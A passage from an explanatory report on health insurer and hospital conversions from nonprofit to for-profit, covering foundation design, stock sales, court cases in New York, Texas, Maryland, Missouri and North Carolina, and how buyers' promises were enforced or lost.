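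Tax rules explain why there were two foundations. The Endowment was a private foundation, which would normally have had to sell down such a large holding within about five years and could not sell shares back to the company. The HealthCare Foundation was a social welfare organization, which could keep the shares longer and sell them back to the company. Mendoza agreed to this only after Blue Cross accepted the main safeguards that apply to private foundations, including limits on lobbying and a requirement to spend 5 percent of assets a year. Mendoza later thought one foundation would have been enough, since two sets of staff, lawyers and accountants cost more.

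Control was harder to settle. Blue Cross first proposed that its own board, including its chief executive, run the foundation. The department ruled that nobody could serve on WellPoint's board and either foundation's board at the same time. Blue Cross could still name the initial directors, but only after a statewide search, and Mendoza could veto up to six candidates, though he never did.

The national association had demands of its own, and could take away the Blue Cross name if California refused them. It required that, for five years, former Blue Cross directors make up a majority of the board holding the stock. Mendoza gave way because losing the name would have lowered the value of the shares. The concession did the public less harm than it might have because most of the money was going to the Endowment, where 13 of the 20 directors had no history with Blue Cross. Former Blue Cross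 directors also had to leave both boards on an agreed schedule.

The association also wanted WellPoint to be independent of its largest shareholder. As long as the foundation held at least 5 percent of the company, it had to vote for the directors chosen by WellPoint's own nominating process. It could support removing a director only for gross misconduct. Some of its shares also went into a voting trust run by Wilmington Trust Company. The *Amended and Restated Voting Trust Agreement* (1997, Law Insider copy) required the trustee to vote those shares on most matters in the same proportions as the other shareholders. Until May 1999 the foundation could keep up to 50 percent of the company's votes outside the trust. The limit then fell to 20 percent, and in May 2001 to the small holding allowed to any other shareholder.

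The foundation therefore owned most of the company but could not choose its directors. It kept all the dividends and could sell its shares, which protected the public's money. If WellPoint's managers made poor decisions, the foundation's main remedy was to sell its shares.

### Selling one company's stock

When the foundations opened, about 65 percent of their combined assets were WellPoint shares. If the share price had halved before they sold any, they would have lost about $950 million, nearly a third of their assets. The shares also gave them a financial interest in WellPoint earning more from its customers, which was awkward for charities meant to widen access to health care.

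The natural response was to sell, but selling a large stake can lower the share price. WellPoint's shares fell by $1.375 in May 1994 on the day Blue Cross offered to give away 12 million of them. The drop cut the value of Blue Cross's own stake by $110 million, more than it had promised to charity over 20 years.

The sale terms helped the foundation sell its WellPoint shares while also protecting the company. Law Insider's copy of the *Amended and Restated Registration Rights Agreement* (1997) let the foundation require WellPoint to arrange a public sale of the foundation's shares, generally at WellPoint's expense. The foundation could do this only once a calendar year, and each sale had to be worth at least $75 million. WellPoint could delay a sale that would interfere with its own financing, or buy the shares itself at their recent average price.

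The foundation sold quickly at first. By June 1997 it was down to 29.9 million shares, or 43 percent of the company. In April 1998 it planned to sell 7 million more for about $470 million. The Los Angeles Times calculated in *Shareholder Selling 10% of WellPoint Stock* (1998) that this would leave the foundation with 33 percent. The planned sale valued the stock at about $67 a share, up from roughly $36 at the time of the conversion, so the foundation missed some of that rise on the shares it sold in the first year.

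By the time of its report for 1999 to 2001, *Health Care in California*, the California HealthCare Foundation had sold its WellPoint stock and passed a net $2.5 billion to the Endowment. The Endowment's part alone was about $600 million more than the entire block of stock had been worth in 1996. Selling in stages raised more than selling everything at once would have, but only because the stock price rose.

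Other charities have been luckier still with a single stock. Ray Cope, who ran the Kate B. Reynolds Charitable Trust in North Carolina, told legislators that the trust's entire $129 million had once been in shares of RJR Nabisco, a tobacco and food company. A buyout then roughly tripled the money the trust had for grants. Few trustees would count on such a gain. Eakes, who favored paying foundations in stock, warned that its value might fall before they could sell.

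### How many foundations, and what they do with the money

Conversion foundations were already common when Blue Cross converted. Eakes counted 81 at the end of 1996, with $9.3 billion between them. The best census, Niggel and Brandon's *Health legacy foundations* (2014), found 306 foundations in 43 states, with $26.2 billion in assets. An earlier list by Grantmakers In Health had only 155. According to Niggel's dissertation, the count runs to the end of 2012 and the asset values are for 2010. Nonprofit Quarterly (2017) put assets at about $27.5 billion and grants at $1.3 billion a year, just under 5 percent of assets.

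Besides foundations created when nonprofits became companies, Grantmakers In Health's totals include foundations formed when one nonprofit transfers assets to another, and existing foundations that receive money from a sale. Most of the 306 are therefore weak evidence of whether a public claim survives a for-profit conversion. The largest are better evidence, and several are in California. The USC Center on Philanthropy and Public Policy's *Health Philanthropy* reported that California's conversion foundations had over $7 billion of the $13 billion held nationally at the time.

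Researchers have studied the conversions more than what the foundations did afterwards, so evidence about independence and spending comes mainly from the foundations themselves, regulators and the press. The spending record is fairly good. By around 2001 the two Blue Cross foundations had distributed more than $600 million in grants, according to Governing, and still had more than $4 billion. Early grants from the California Endowment included $650,286 to expand care for pregnant women with low incomes. The Endowment now reports more than $3 billion in assets, about as much as Blue Cross gave up in 1996, though prices have roughly doubled since then.

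The HealthCare Foundation is the best test of independence because former Blue Cross directors made up a majority of its first board. It funded some projects that also served the industry, such as $1.2 million for a data network linking health care businesses. But it also worked with Consumers Union, which had fought Blue Cross over the conversion, to publish a guide comparing the Medicare plans that private insurers sold in California. The guide warned that more expensive plans were not necessarily better.

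## Blue Cross conversions that were diverted, refused or paid nothing

Blue Cross of California eventually accepted that everything it owned should go to charity, but three Blue Cross plans with similar origins had very different outcomes for the public. New York's legislature put most of its plan's value into state health programs, largely to raise health workers' pay. The Texas attorney general lost a claim to $350 million because the courts decided that the insurer had never been a charity. Maryland's insurance commissioner refused to let the state's plan convert.

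### New York's legislature takes the proceeds

Empire Blue Cross and Blue Shield started in 1934, when many of New York's hospitals were close to bankruptcy. For a monthly fee it covered up to 21 days of hospital care a year, so workers could afford treatment and hospitals got paid. Empire took all applicants and charged everyone in an area the same rate. New York exempted it from state and local taxes and gave it better terms with hospitals than commercial insurers had. According to Judge Read in *Consumers Union of U.S., Inc. v. State* (2005), commercial insurers attracted healthier customers with lower rates, and Empire lost about $800 million and half its subscribers between 1986 and 1995. In 1993 the state gave it $100 million to keep it from running out of cash.

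Empire decided that it needed investors' money. It first planned to move its business into a for-profit company, sell some of the shares, and transfer the proceeds and all the remaining shares to a new health foundation, so that the public would receive the full value. The state's superintendent of insurance approved the plan in December 1999, reasoning that Empire was only exchanging its assets for others of equal value and so was not converting. California's regulator had made a similar argument in 1993. Attorney General Eliot Spitzer disagreed. State law provided that no nonprofit health insurer "shall be converted into a corporation organized for pecuniary profit", and Spitzer concluded that only the legislature could lift that ban. Empire dropped the plan and asked for a new law.

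That request gave other groups a say in where the money went. The Greater New York Hospital Association and Local 1199, the health workers' union, opposed the bill, and it failed to pass. According to Judge G.B. Smith, who dissented in part from Read's ruling, the directors then wrote to Governor George Pataki and the leaders of the legislature in August 2001, asking the legislature to substitute its judgment for theirs on what should happen to Empire's assets. The people who later sued alleged that the hospitals and the union had already dropped their opposition in exchange for a commitment on half of the money, and that the union and Pataki negotiated in secret to fund a labor contract from Empire's assets. No court tested these allegations, because the case ended before trial.

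The new law took effect in January 2002. It allowed Empire to convert and divided its value as follows:

- 95 percent went to a "public asset fund", whose five directors the governor and legislative leaders appointed. The fund passed its money to an existing state pool for health programs.
- 5 percent went to a new charitable foundation, which was to widen access to health care.

The pool paid for recruiting and keeping health care workers, a prescription plan for older people, cancer treatment and Medicaid for disabled people, among other things. Read estimated that about 65 percent of the money went to recruitment and retention over three years. That fits California Healthline's *Use of Empire Blue Cross Blue Shield Conversion Funds Debated* (2002), which reported that the state expected $1.1 billion and planned raises worth about $700 million. A foundation with $1.1 billion that spent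 5 percent a year could have given away $55 million annually, for as long as its investment returns covered the spending. Consumers Union (2002), which had fought for the public's share in California, called the law a "staggering loss" for New York.

The legislature also tried to settle the legal objections in advance. Under the law, any conversion the superintendent approved counted as fair to Empire, and the listed uses of the money counted as being "as near as may be" to Empire's original purposes. Courts normally apply that test, known as cy pres, but here the legislature, which would control the money, decided the question itself. The law also overrode any conflicting duties and gave Empire's directors immunity for their part in the conversion.

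### The case against New York's law

Consumers Union, which bought its employees' health cover from Empire, sued in August 2002 together with five individual subscribers and several organizations that worked with sick people. They wanted all of the proceeds to go to a foundation with Empire's mission, but did not object to the conversion itself. During the case, Empire's new parent company, WellChoice, sold about a fifth of its shares to the public at $25 each, which valued the company at about $2 billion. The trial judge ordered the state to hold the proceeds in a separate account.

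The plaintiffs first had to show that they had standing. The New York Appellate Division's *Consumers Union of U.S., Inc. v State of New York* (2004) records that the lower courts dismissed the organizations, including the New York City chapter of the Multiple Sclerosis Society, for lack of standing. The subscribers' claim was also weak under the usual rule, because Empire's mission served the public as a whole and its customers had no greater right to its assets than anyone else. But the Court of Appeals, New York's highest court, made an exception for the subscribers because billions of dollars were at stake and no one else was likely to sue. The attorney general was obliged to defend the state's law, and Empire's directors had immunity and no reason to object.

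The subscribers then lost on every claim. Read held that they had no property interest in Empire's assets, whether as customers or as members of the public. The state had not seized Empire's own property either, because the law allowed Empire to convert but did not require it to, and Empire chose to. Any other route would also have required Empire to give up its assets for purposes like its own. Read also rejected the subscribers' argument that Empire's charter was a contract with the public, which the state had impaired. A nonprofit must follow the purposes in its charter, but that does not make them a contract that the public can enforce.

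The most important question was whether raising health workers' pay matched Empire's mission. Judge Read found that it did, because Empire had been a source of money for hospitals since 1934 and had also insured people who could not get cover elsewhere. That is a fair reading of Empire's history, and the state also had a claim to the money because it had subsidized the company for decades. However, the court asked only whether the uses fell within a reasonable interpretation of a broad purpose. The ordinary test would have required it to compare the options, and Empire's own directors had earlier thought that a foundation for access to health care was the best match.

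Both dissenters worried about the precedent. Judge Robert Smith imagined a law that forced an art museum to spend 95 percent of its money on building prisons, but Read dismissed the example as far removed from the facts. G.B. Smith objected mainly to the immunity, arguing that the directors had a duty to pursue Empire's mission and that the legislature should not have removed that duty without explaining why.

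In September 2005 WellPoint, then the country's largest health insurer, agreed to buy WellChoice for $6.5 billion. ThinkAdvisor's *WellPoint Makes $6.5 Billion Deal for New York Blues Plan* (2005) reported that the state's fund held about 52 million WellChoice shares and would receive about $2 billion in cash and 27 million WellPoint shares. The package was worth about $4 billion, three times what the fund's shares had been worth at the 2002 offering price. That would have been a larger endowment than California's two Blue Cross foundations shared in 1996. KFF Health News' *Health Insurer WellPoint Near Deal To Purchase WellChoice, Parent of Empire BCBS*, summarizing a New York Times article, reported that all of it was to go toward the pay of Local 1199's members.

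### Texas and the insurer's "members"

In July 1996 Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Texas agreed to merge into the Illinois Blue Cross plan. The Texas attorney general sued to stop it, arguing that the insurer was a charity and had to preserve its assets for charitable purposes. In September 1998, after the trial judge had told them how the case would come out but before the final judgment, the two sides reached a partial settlement. The merger could go ahead, and if the courts ultimately held that the insurer was a charity, the merged company would pay $350 million plus interest to charities that the attorney general chose.

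Everything then depended on one question, which the Texas Court of Appeals' *Greg Abbott v. Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Texas, Inc* answered in July 2003. The insurer's 1939 articles of incorporation pointed both ways. One clause read: "This corporation will be one of charity and benevolence". But the clause that stated its purpose was to run a nonprofit plan providing hospital care "to the members". The court held that the purpose clause was the stronger of the two. A charity must serve the public or some indefinite part of it, and this company served people who had paid to join. (OpenAI's nonprofit, whose beneficiaries are all of humanity, would not fail that test.)

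The attorney general relied on the 1939 state law that authorized such plans. The law described them as "charitable, benevolent and nonprofit" corporations, and the legislature passed it at the end of the Depression, when many families could not pay a hospital bill. In the attorney general's view, the insurer became a charity when it was founded and could not stop being one. The court replied that the law also referred to serving members, and that a legislature can respond to a public need by allowing private organizations to meet it.

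The company's conduct also counted against the attorney general. The two sides had agreed on nearly 450 statements of fact before the trial, and some of these were very damaging to the claim:

- The insurer had never received a charitable donation or given anyone free insurance.
- It set its rates at market levels and always intended them to produce a surplus.
- It had never served as the state's insurer of last resort.
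- Between 1977 and 1996, its own charitable giving never exceeded about 0.07 percent of its revenue in any year.

The trial judge also found that the insurer paid federal income tax, but this is weaker evidence. Blue Cross plans in general had lost their full tax exemption by the 1990s, so the company's tax status then showed little about what its founders had intended.

The underlying dispute was whether a nonprofit's status depends on how it was founded or how it behaves. If behavior can decide it, a nonprofit that acts like a business for long enough may free its assets from any public claim. The court found that the company had no charitable purpose to begin with, and so had none to abandon. Consumer Reports published a brief urging the Texas Supreme Court to take the case, but it declined in 2004, and the public received none of the $350 million.

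### Maryland refuses a sale

CareFirst was the nonprofit parent of the Blue Cross plans in Maryland, Delaware and the Washington, D.C., area. In January 2002 it applied to convert to a for-profit company and sell itself to WellPoint for $1.3 billion, with the proceeds going to foundations in the three places. Maryland's insurance commissioner, Steven Larsen, held hearings for more than a year, gathered over 85,000 pages of documents and obtained ten expert reports. He rejected the sale in March 2003 for reasons given in Maryland Insurance Administration (2003).

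Maryland's 1998 conversion law barred the commissioner from approving a sale unless the parties had taken steps to ensure that the public's foundation received fair value and that none of the nonprofit's assets went to its officers or directors. CareFirst accepted that the public owned all of its value, so Larsen did not have to decide whether it was a charity. CareFirst also had to prove that it met the law's conditions, whereas in Texas the attorney general had to prove that the insurer was a charity. The burden of proof mattered when experts disagreed over executive pay. Larsen wrote: "In a battle of the experts, CareFirst necessarily loses".

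#### The price

CareFirst had invited bids from WellPoint and from Trigon, the parent of Virginia's Blue Cross plan. Its board had not obtained a valuation first, so it had no independent way to judge the offers. Larsen found that the auction seemed designed to end in a tie:

1. CareFirst told Trigon that the number of seats it would get on Trigon's board was important. Trigon raised its offer from three seats to five.
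2. Trigon opened at the price for which CareFirst later agreed to sell itself. It was willing to pay more, but CareFirst never asked it to.
3. WellPoint bid less at first. CareFirst encouraged it to raise its bid, and it matched Trigon's price.
4. With the two bids level, the parties spent months negotiating over bonuses, jobs and the role of CareFirst's chief executive, William Jews.

The investment bank that told the board the price was fair stood to earn $13 million, most of it only if the sale went through. William Jews, CareFirst's chief executive, said the company would rely on the regulators to make sure it got fair value. Steven Larsen, Maryland's insurance commissioner, rejected this approach because a regulator can check a price against formulas but can't find out what rival buyers would have paid.

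WellPoint raised its offer to $1.37 billion in January 2003, all in cash. The state's adviser, the Blackstone Group, valued CareFirst at $1.45 billion to $1.65 billion, or $80 million to $280 million more than the offer. Larsen treated that range as a minimum because the auction had been flawed. The Maryland General Assembly cited independent valuations of $1.7 billion to $1.8 billion. These estimates depend heavily on the date. Blackstone's fell between August 2002 and February 2003 because the shares of comparable insurers had lost value.

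#### The bonuses

The original deal would have paid CareFirst's executives more than $68 million. (Capital News Service's *Maryland, District Battle Over CareFirst's Future* (2003) puts the figure at $119 million.) WellPoint acknowledged that it would have added the $68 million to the purchase price if CareFirst's board had not demanded it for the executives. When the parties cut the payments in January 2003, the purchase price rose by about the same amount.

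Some large payments remained. Executives who stayed with WellPoint for two years, or whom it dismissed without cause, would get a bonus equal to the severance pay they had given up. In 2002, after the first bonuses became public, the legislature had banned any payment to officers for a conversion except pay for continued work. Larsen found that the executives' salaries, annual bonuses and stock options already paid them for their work, so the extra money rewarded them for completing the sale and violated the ban. CareFirst could fairly complain that the ban was newer than its deal with WellPoint, but the finding on price was enough by itself to block the sale.

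#### The board's conduct

Under its charter, CareFirst's mission was to provide insurance at "minimum cost and expense". Larsen found that the board had hardly discussed what giving up nonprofit status would mean for that mission, and had never studied how either bidder would affect policyholders. It had not analyzed the option of staying as it was. The board ruled out one possible nonprofit partner, Highmark, because Highmark had not converted.

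CareFirst justified the sale by saying it needed capital to compete. Larsen found that the company was already the dominant insurer in Maryland and could pay for its own investments, apart from acquisitions that antitrust law might have blocked anyway. Its profits had risen 13 percent in 2002, to $104 million. Larsen concluded that enriching the executives had been an important motive for choosing WellPoint, if not the main one.

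Larsen also criticized CareFirst for behaving like a for-profit company. For example, it had withdrawn one of its health plans, which pushed several thousand customers into the state's program for people whom insurers would not cover. Commercial behavior had helped the Texas insurer show that it owed the public nothing. But Maryland law had already established that CareFirst's assets were public, so its behavior was evidence that the board had neglected its duty.

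#### What the legislature did next

WellPoint did not appeal (*WellPoint Won’t Appeal Maryland Rejection*, Los Angeles Times, 2003). In May 2003 the governor signed two identical bills that the legislature had passed in response. They barred CareFirst from converting for five years, replaced its board and created a committee to oversee it. They also gave nonprofit health plans new duties and let the commissioner order a plan to pay a tax on its premiums in certain circumstances. The Maryland Insurance Administration had to review whether the conduct Larsen described had broken the law.

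The new law also affected CareFirst's plans outside the state. In October 2003 Lawrence Mirel, the District of Columbia's insurance commissioner, told CareFirst to ignore the law, arguing that the District should control its own plan.

The refusal left Maryland without a new endowment, which might have been about $1 billion, but the public kept a nonprofit insurer with clearer duties and a different board. *Analyzing the CareFirst Decision* (2003), by the consumer advocates at Community Catalyst, called the ruling an important precedent after nearly a decade of Blue Cross conversions. Whether refusing the conversion was better for the public depends on how the insurer behaved afterwards, since a nonprofit that sells insurance on commercial terms gives the public little that a for-profit company would not.

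### The state's own interest in the money

New York law required Empire, like the Texas insurer, to serve its customers, described in the statute as its "members and subscribers". But New York also required a dissolving nonprofit of Empire's type to pass its assets to organizations doing similar work, so the public's claim did not depend on whether Empire was a charity. The wording of a charter therefore matters most where no statute deals with conversions. Even then, the public may still benefit if a court rules that the insurer was not a charity. Wisconsin's courts also held that their Blue Cross plan was not a charity, yet the proceeds of its conversion went to medical schools.

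In New York, the greater risk to a foundation was the state's own need for money. Maryland's legislature had given itself similar power. It alone would decide how to spend the proceeds of a conversion, and it could spend them on anything that would "improve the health status" of residents, which Larsen warned could include a gymnasium or a swimming pool. If WellPoint had then dropped unprofitable customers, there might have been no money left to insure them. Larsen counted this risk against the sale. New York's superintendent had much less room to count such a risk against a conversion, because the legislature there had already declared its chosen uses of the proceeds proper.

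State spending is not always worse than a foundation's. LECG, a consulting firm Larsen hired, calculated that a $1 billion endowment would give Maryland $40 million to $47 million a year. If the state put $40 million into Medicaid, the federal government would match it, and the combined $80 million could insure 17,000 to 32,000 more adults. Conversion foundations usually make small, temporary grants to clinics and similar projects, and the consultants thought such foundations were poorly suited to paying for insurance. But legislators can cut existing health spending when the new money arrives, and the public may then gain nothing.

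A foundation has more legal protection once it owns the money. Illinois let the utility Commonwealth Edison sell its power plants for $4.8 billion on condition that it put $225 million into a new energy conservation foundation. The legislature later ordered the foundation to give $125 million to the state. The foundation sued, and a federal appeals court ruled that the order was an unconstitutional taking of its property. New York had set its terms before Empire's conversion, when no foundation yet had any property for the state to take, and Read distinguished the two cases on that ground.

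Regulators also generally have more bargaining power before a deal closes. Larsen could refuse CareFirst's sale because it needed the state's approval to close. In Texas the attorney general let the merger close in exchange for a payment that depended on winning the appeal, and had no way to demand anything after losing it. A late challenge can still succeed. Missouri's attorney general and the state's main Blue Cross plan fought for years in court over assets the plan had moved into a for-profit company, and a settlement eventually created a health foundation.

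## Hospital sales: promises enforced, expired and cut off in bankruptcy

A company that needs an attorney general's approval to buy a business has good reason to make promises, and less reason to keep them once it owns the business. Sales of nonprofit hospitals show what happens to such promises after the sale. Patients will still depend on the same emergency rooms, so sellers and regulators usually ask the buyer for more than a fair price, such as keeping services open, investing in the buildings or treating people who cannot pay. OpenAI's 2025 commitments to two attorneys general are promises of the same general kind.

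A foundation in Kansas City sued to enforce a hospital buyer's promises and won, and a similar case in Asheville, North Carolina, is waiting for trial. In Massachusetts the main promises expired years before the hospitals' owner went bankrupt. In California a bankruptcy judge released a buyer from such promises.

### Kansas City's foundation goes to court

In 2003 HCA, the country's largest for-profit hospital chain, bought the hospitals of Health Midwest, a nonprofit system in the Kansas City area. Insurance Journal (2013) put the price at about $1.1 billion. The proceeds endowed a conversion foundation, the Health Care Foundation of Greater Kansas City.

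HCA also promised to spend $450 million on capital improvements and to provide at least as much charity care as the nonprofit hospitals had. Relias Media's *HCA must pay $162 million for charity care problems* puts the earlier level at $65 million a year. In 2009 the foundation sued HCA for breaking its commitments.

The foundation could sue because it had rights under a contract, whereas members of the public generally lack standing to sue over a charity's property. Judge John Torrence found HCA liable to the foundation itself, according to KCUR's *Judge Orders HCA To Pay $434 Million To Health Care Foundation* (2015). The foundation also had an endowment to pay its lawyers, and it stood to collect the damages. An attorney general would have had many other cases to pursue and less to gain from this one.

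The two sides disagreed about what counted as a capital improvement. The foundation argued that HCA had to spend the $450 million on the hospitals it had bought. HCA argued that the new hospitals it had built in Independence and Lee's Summit, both in the Kansas City area, satisfied the agreement. Each reading has some merit, because a new hospital improves care in the region but does not repair the old ones, and the buyer can build it wherever it expects the most profitable patients.

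Torrence largely agreed with the foundation. After a three-week trial in 2011, he ruled in January 2013 that HCA owed $162 million for spending too little on the hospitals. He also found that HCA had broken its promise on charity care, and he ordered an extensive audit. The final judgment, in December 2015, was $433,725,593, according to Health Capital Consultants' *HCA Hit with $400 Million Judgment by Missouri Court*. Of this, $167.1 million was interest, and about $27 million was for attorneys' fees, expenses and the interest on them, according to The Pitch's *Jackson County judge orders HCA Midwest to pay $434 million*. That leaves roughly $240 million for the broken promises, nearly $80 million more than the judge had found before the audit.

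Torrence compounded the interest annually, as the foundation had asked. If courts added no interest, a company that owed $100 million could profit from delay by investing the money while the case went on and keeping the returns.

HCA appealed, and the Missouri Court of Appeals cut the award by more than half. The court counted the new hospitals toward part of HCA's commitment, according to KCUR's *Appeals Court Cuts Award To Health Care Foundation From $434M To $188M* (2017). Becker's Hospital Review's *Appeals court reduces judgment against HCA to $188M* reported that the judges rejected the foundation's argument that the agreement covered only existing facilities.

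The remaining $188 million was still about 17 percent of what HCA had paid for the hospitals. The appeals court ruled almost 14 years after the sale, but a promise to spend a stated sum can be enforced even after such a delay, because a court can compare the company's accounts with the promise and order it to pay the difference.

### Asheville and the words "shall not discontinue"

HCA bought another nonprofit system, Mission Health, in 2019, for $1.5 billion according to WFDD (2026). The sale funded a new foundation, Dogwood Health Trust. Mission's largest hospital, in Asheville, treats patients from across western North Carolina.

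State law gave the attorney general, Josh Stein, only limited power to review the sale. A charity must give 30 days' notice before selling most of its property, and the attorney general may extend the review by 30 days. Stein determined that HCA was paying a fair market price, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Josh Stein Sues HCA* (2023). His office required several changes to the contract and told the parties in January 2019 that it did not object.

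The North Carolina Business Court's *Order and Opinion on Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment and Motion to Exclude* (2026) describes the history of the contract and the lawsuit that followed. For ten years, HCA "shall not discontinue the provision of" the services on an attached list, which include emergency, trauma and cancer care. HCA can stop providing a service if an advisory board consents in writing, or if events outside HCA's control make the service impossible or commercially unreasonable. HCA also promised not to sell or close Mission Hospital for ten years.

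HCA's duty to provide services weakens in early 2029 but does not end. From then on, HCA must continue the services only until the hospital lacks the qualified doctors or clinical staff to provide them. This condition makes the protection less reliable, because HCA's own pay and working conditions affect whether doctors stay.

Stein sued HCA in December 2023, alleging that emergency and cancer care had deteriorated so badly that HCA had broken the contract. Jeff Jackson, who succeeded Stein as attorney general, has continued the case. HCA denies the allegations. Both sides asked Judge Julianna Earp to decide the main questions without a trial, and in July 2026 Earp ruled on four disputed phrases:

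| Words in the contract | The attorney general's reading | HCA's reading | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| "shall not discontinue" | Keep the listed services at no less than their level before the sale | Do not eliminate a listed service completely | Ambiguous, so a trial must decide |
| "provision" | Do whatever is necessary to deliver the services | Supply the building, staff and equipment for doctors who choose to use them | The attorney general is right |
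| "Oncology Services" | Includes complex treatment of adults with blood cancers | Excludes it, because the negotiators removed the word "hematology" | Ambiguous, so a trial must decide |
| "generally consistent with the current Level II Trauma Program" | Staffing in 2023 was too low to meet this | Occasional lapses are allowed, and the hospital kept its Level II status | Unclear, so a trial must decide |

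How the evidence on cancer care is judged depends heavily on these definitions. Mission's own oncologists saw 128 new cancer patients in December 2022. They saw 10 in December 2023, after an outside group of oncologists and one of the hospital's own had left. Those 10 patients help HCA's case if it only had to avoid ending the service, but the fall is hard to defend if it had to maintain the earlier level. For complex blood cancers, HCA cites at least four patients it has treated since 2023, whom the attorney general describes as emergency exceptions.

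The trauma promise is more specific, because the American College of Surgeons publishes standards for Level II trauma centers. One of them allows no more than two patients per nurse in intensive care. Two Mission employees testified that nurses often had three. The hospital's chief nursing officer at the time testified that this happened less than four times a month. HCA pointed out that a hospital does not automatically lose its status for breaking this standard. Earp replied that about 48 lapses a year might still not be "generally consistent" with the program. The attorney general lost outright only on the claim about gaps in ear, nose and throat surgery, for lack of evidence.

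#### How the wording stayed vague

The negotiators knew the wording was a problem. In August 2018 Mission's chief executive, Ronald Paulus, told HCA that Mission's board cared about two things, the size of the foundation and keeping the hospital's services for at least ten years. Paulus wanted the contract to describe services "generally consistent" with those at signing. HCA resisted an open-ended duty, which was reasonable for a buyer taking on a ten-year obligation. Paulus accepted a literal list, writing that "if we don't trust one another, we shouldn't do the deal."

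While the attorney general's office was still reviewing the sale, one of its lawyers, Jennifer Harrod, told colleagues that Mission's board believed HCA had agreed to maintain current services at current levels. She wrote that the contract contained no such promise and that HCA said it would not have agreed to one. HCA now argues that the attorney general cannot adopt the board's reading after approving the sale. The attorney general's lawyers answer that Harrod meant all of the hospital's services, not only those on the list. Earp left this dispute for trial as well.

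The office obtained other changes to the contract, but none to the promise about services. HCA needed the letter of non-objection then, and it has had no comparable reason to accept clearer wording since.

#### Who can enforce the contract

Dogwood has the right to enforce HCA's promises, much as the Kansas City foundation did, but the attorney general brought this lawsuit. The contract allows that only in steps:

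1. The attorney general concludes that Dogwood has failed to enforce HCA's obligations, and notifies it.
2. Dogwood has 40 days to take appropriate action.
3. If it does not, the attorney general may enforce the obligations on Dogwood's behalf.

Earp described this power as a contractual right, not a governmental power. A procedural mistake could therefore end the attorney general's case before anyone decides whether HCA kept its promises. HCA disputes whether Dogwood received proper notice, and neither side asked Earp to settle that question in July. In October 2026 HCA was disputing the state's authority to enforce the agreement, according to North Carolina Health News' *7 years after Mission deal, HCA disputes state’s authority* (2026), which quotes state senator Julie Mayfield calling the move "grasping at straws".

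Buncombe County, where Asheville is, also tried to join the lawsuit, but the Business Court refused (WUNC, *Buncombe County can't be part of Stein's lawsuit against HCA*, 2024). Although the county's residents use the hospital, the right to enforce the contract belongs to Dogwood and, indirectly, to the attorney general.

An independent monitor, Affiliated Monitors of Boston, also reviews HCA's compliance. In July 2026 it announced that it had found "potential non-compliance" during 2025, its third such finding in as many years. McDowell News' *Judge clears path to trial against HCA* reports that the monitor has repeatedly said the lawsuit will likely determine how the agreement is enforced. The monitor's reports regularly inform the public, but for three years they have not led to a remedy.

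Federal inspectors have been harsher, finding patients in "immediate jeopardy" at Mission Hospital four times in five years, most recently in January 2026, according to a statement by Jackson quoted in Carolina Journal's *Retiring judge allows Jackson’s Asheville hospital lawsuit to proceed*. Immediate jeopardy is the most serious finding a hospital can receive. It concerns the rules for hospitals that treat Medicare and Medicaid patients, so it is evidence in the contract case but does not decide it.

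The court had not set a trial date when Earp ruled, and Earp is retiring. More than three-quarters of the ten-year term has passed. The lawsuit concerns conditions in 2023, so even a complete victory would come too late to help the patients who went without care that year.

### Massachusetts and promises with early end dates

In October 2010 Martha Coakley, the attorney general of Massachusetts, approved the sale of Caritas Christi, a chain of six Catholic hospitals. The buyer was Steward Health Care System, an affiliate of the private equity firm Cerberus Capital Management, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Statement of the Attorney General as to the Caritas Christi Transaction* (2010). Coakley negotiated extra protections, which Fierce Healthcare's *AG Coakley Restructures Deal with Steward as Part of Office's Review* and the Dorchester Reporter's *Coakley gives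 approval to Caritas deal* (2010) both list. Those with a stated term ended as follows:

| Condition | Term | Ended |
|---|---|---|
| Steward may not transfer the six hospitals | 3 years | Late 2013 |
| Steward may not close any of them | 3 years, or 5 if certain financial measures are met | Late 2013 or late 2015 |
| Steward pays $1.5 million for the state to monitor the effects of the sale | 5 years | Late 2015 |

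The deal also included $400 million for hospital improvements and a ban on cutting inpatient psychiatric and detoxification beds. *Coakley Brokers Deal for Caritas and Cerberus* noted at the time that the deal did not create a foundation. Instead, it secured the pensions of 13,000 employees and retirees. That was a real benefit, but unlike in Kansas City, no private body had both a contract right and an endowment, so enforcement was up to the state.

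The ban on closures had another weakness. If the financial measures concerned the hospitals' own results, as seems likely, the ban lasted longer for hospitals that were doing well than for those losing money, which an owner is most likely to close.

Coakley wanted the monitoring to record why the new model had succeeded or failed. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Reports on Steward Health Care System* (December 2015) covered both the company's compliance with the purchase agreements and its wider effects. By then the limits on transfers and closures had expired or nearly expired, so the reports came at a good time to evaluate the sale but too late to help the state enforce those limits.

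In 2016 Steward sold the land and buildings of its Massachusetts hospitals to a real estate company, Medical Properties Trust, for about $1.25 billion and leased them back. The hospitals then owed rent on property they had previously owned. A ban on transferring the hospitals might have blocked the sale, or at least given the attorney general a reason to negotiate over it, but that ban had ended about three years earlier.

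Steward filed for bankruptcy in May 2024. In August it closed Carney Hospital in Boston, one of the original six, and Nashoba Valley Medical Center, which it had bought separately.

A longer term would have helped only in part. If Coakley had obtained ten years, as the sellers of Mission Health did, the ban on transfers would still have been in force when Steward sold the land, but the ban on closures would have ended in 2020, four years before Carney closed. And a company that has run out of money cannot keep a hospital open, even if its promise to do so is still in force.

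Coakley's later conditions were somewhat stronger. When Steward bought hospitals in Taunton and Quincy in 2011, it agreed not to sell either for at least five years. HealthLeaders reported, citing the attorney general's office, that the conditions would also bind any later buyer. California's attorney general also intended the conditions on the hospitals that became Verity Health to bind later buyers, and a bankruptcy court tested whether they did.

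### Verity and sales "free and clear"

Bankruptcy law lets an insolvent company sell its property "free and clear" of other people's interests in it, if a judge approves and the sale meets one of several legal tests. Suppose a buyer pays $100 million for a bankrupt hospital with a $60 million mortgage. The buyer owns the hospital without the mortgage, and the bank ordinarily gets its $60 million out of the price. Buyers will pay more for property when they know they cannot be held to old claims on it.

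This works well for debts, which the sale price can repay, but a promise to keep an emergency room open is not a sum of money. If a judge treats the promise as an interest in the property, it can disappear, and the public gets nothing in exchange.

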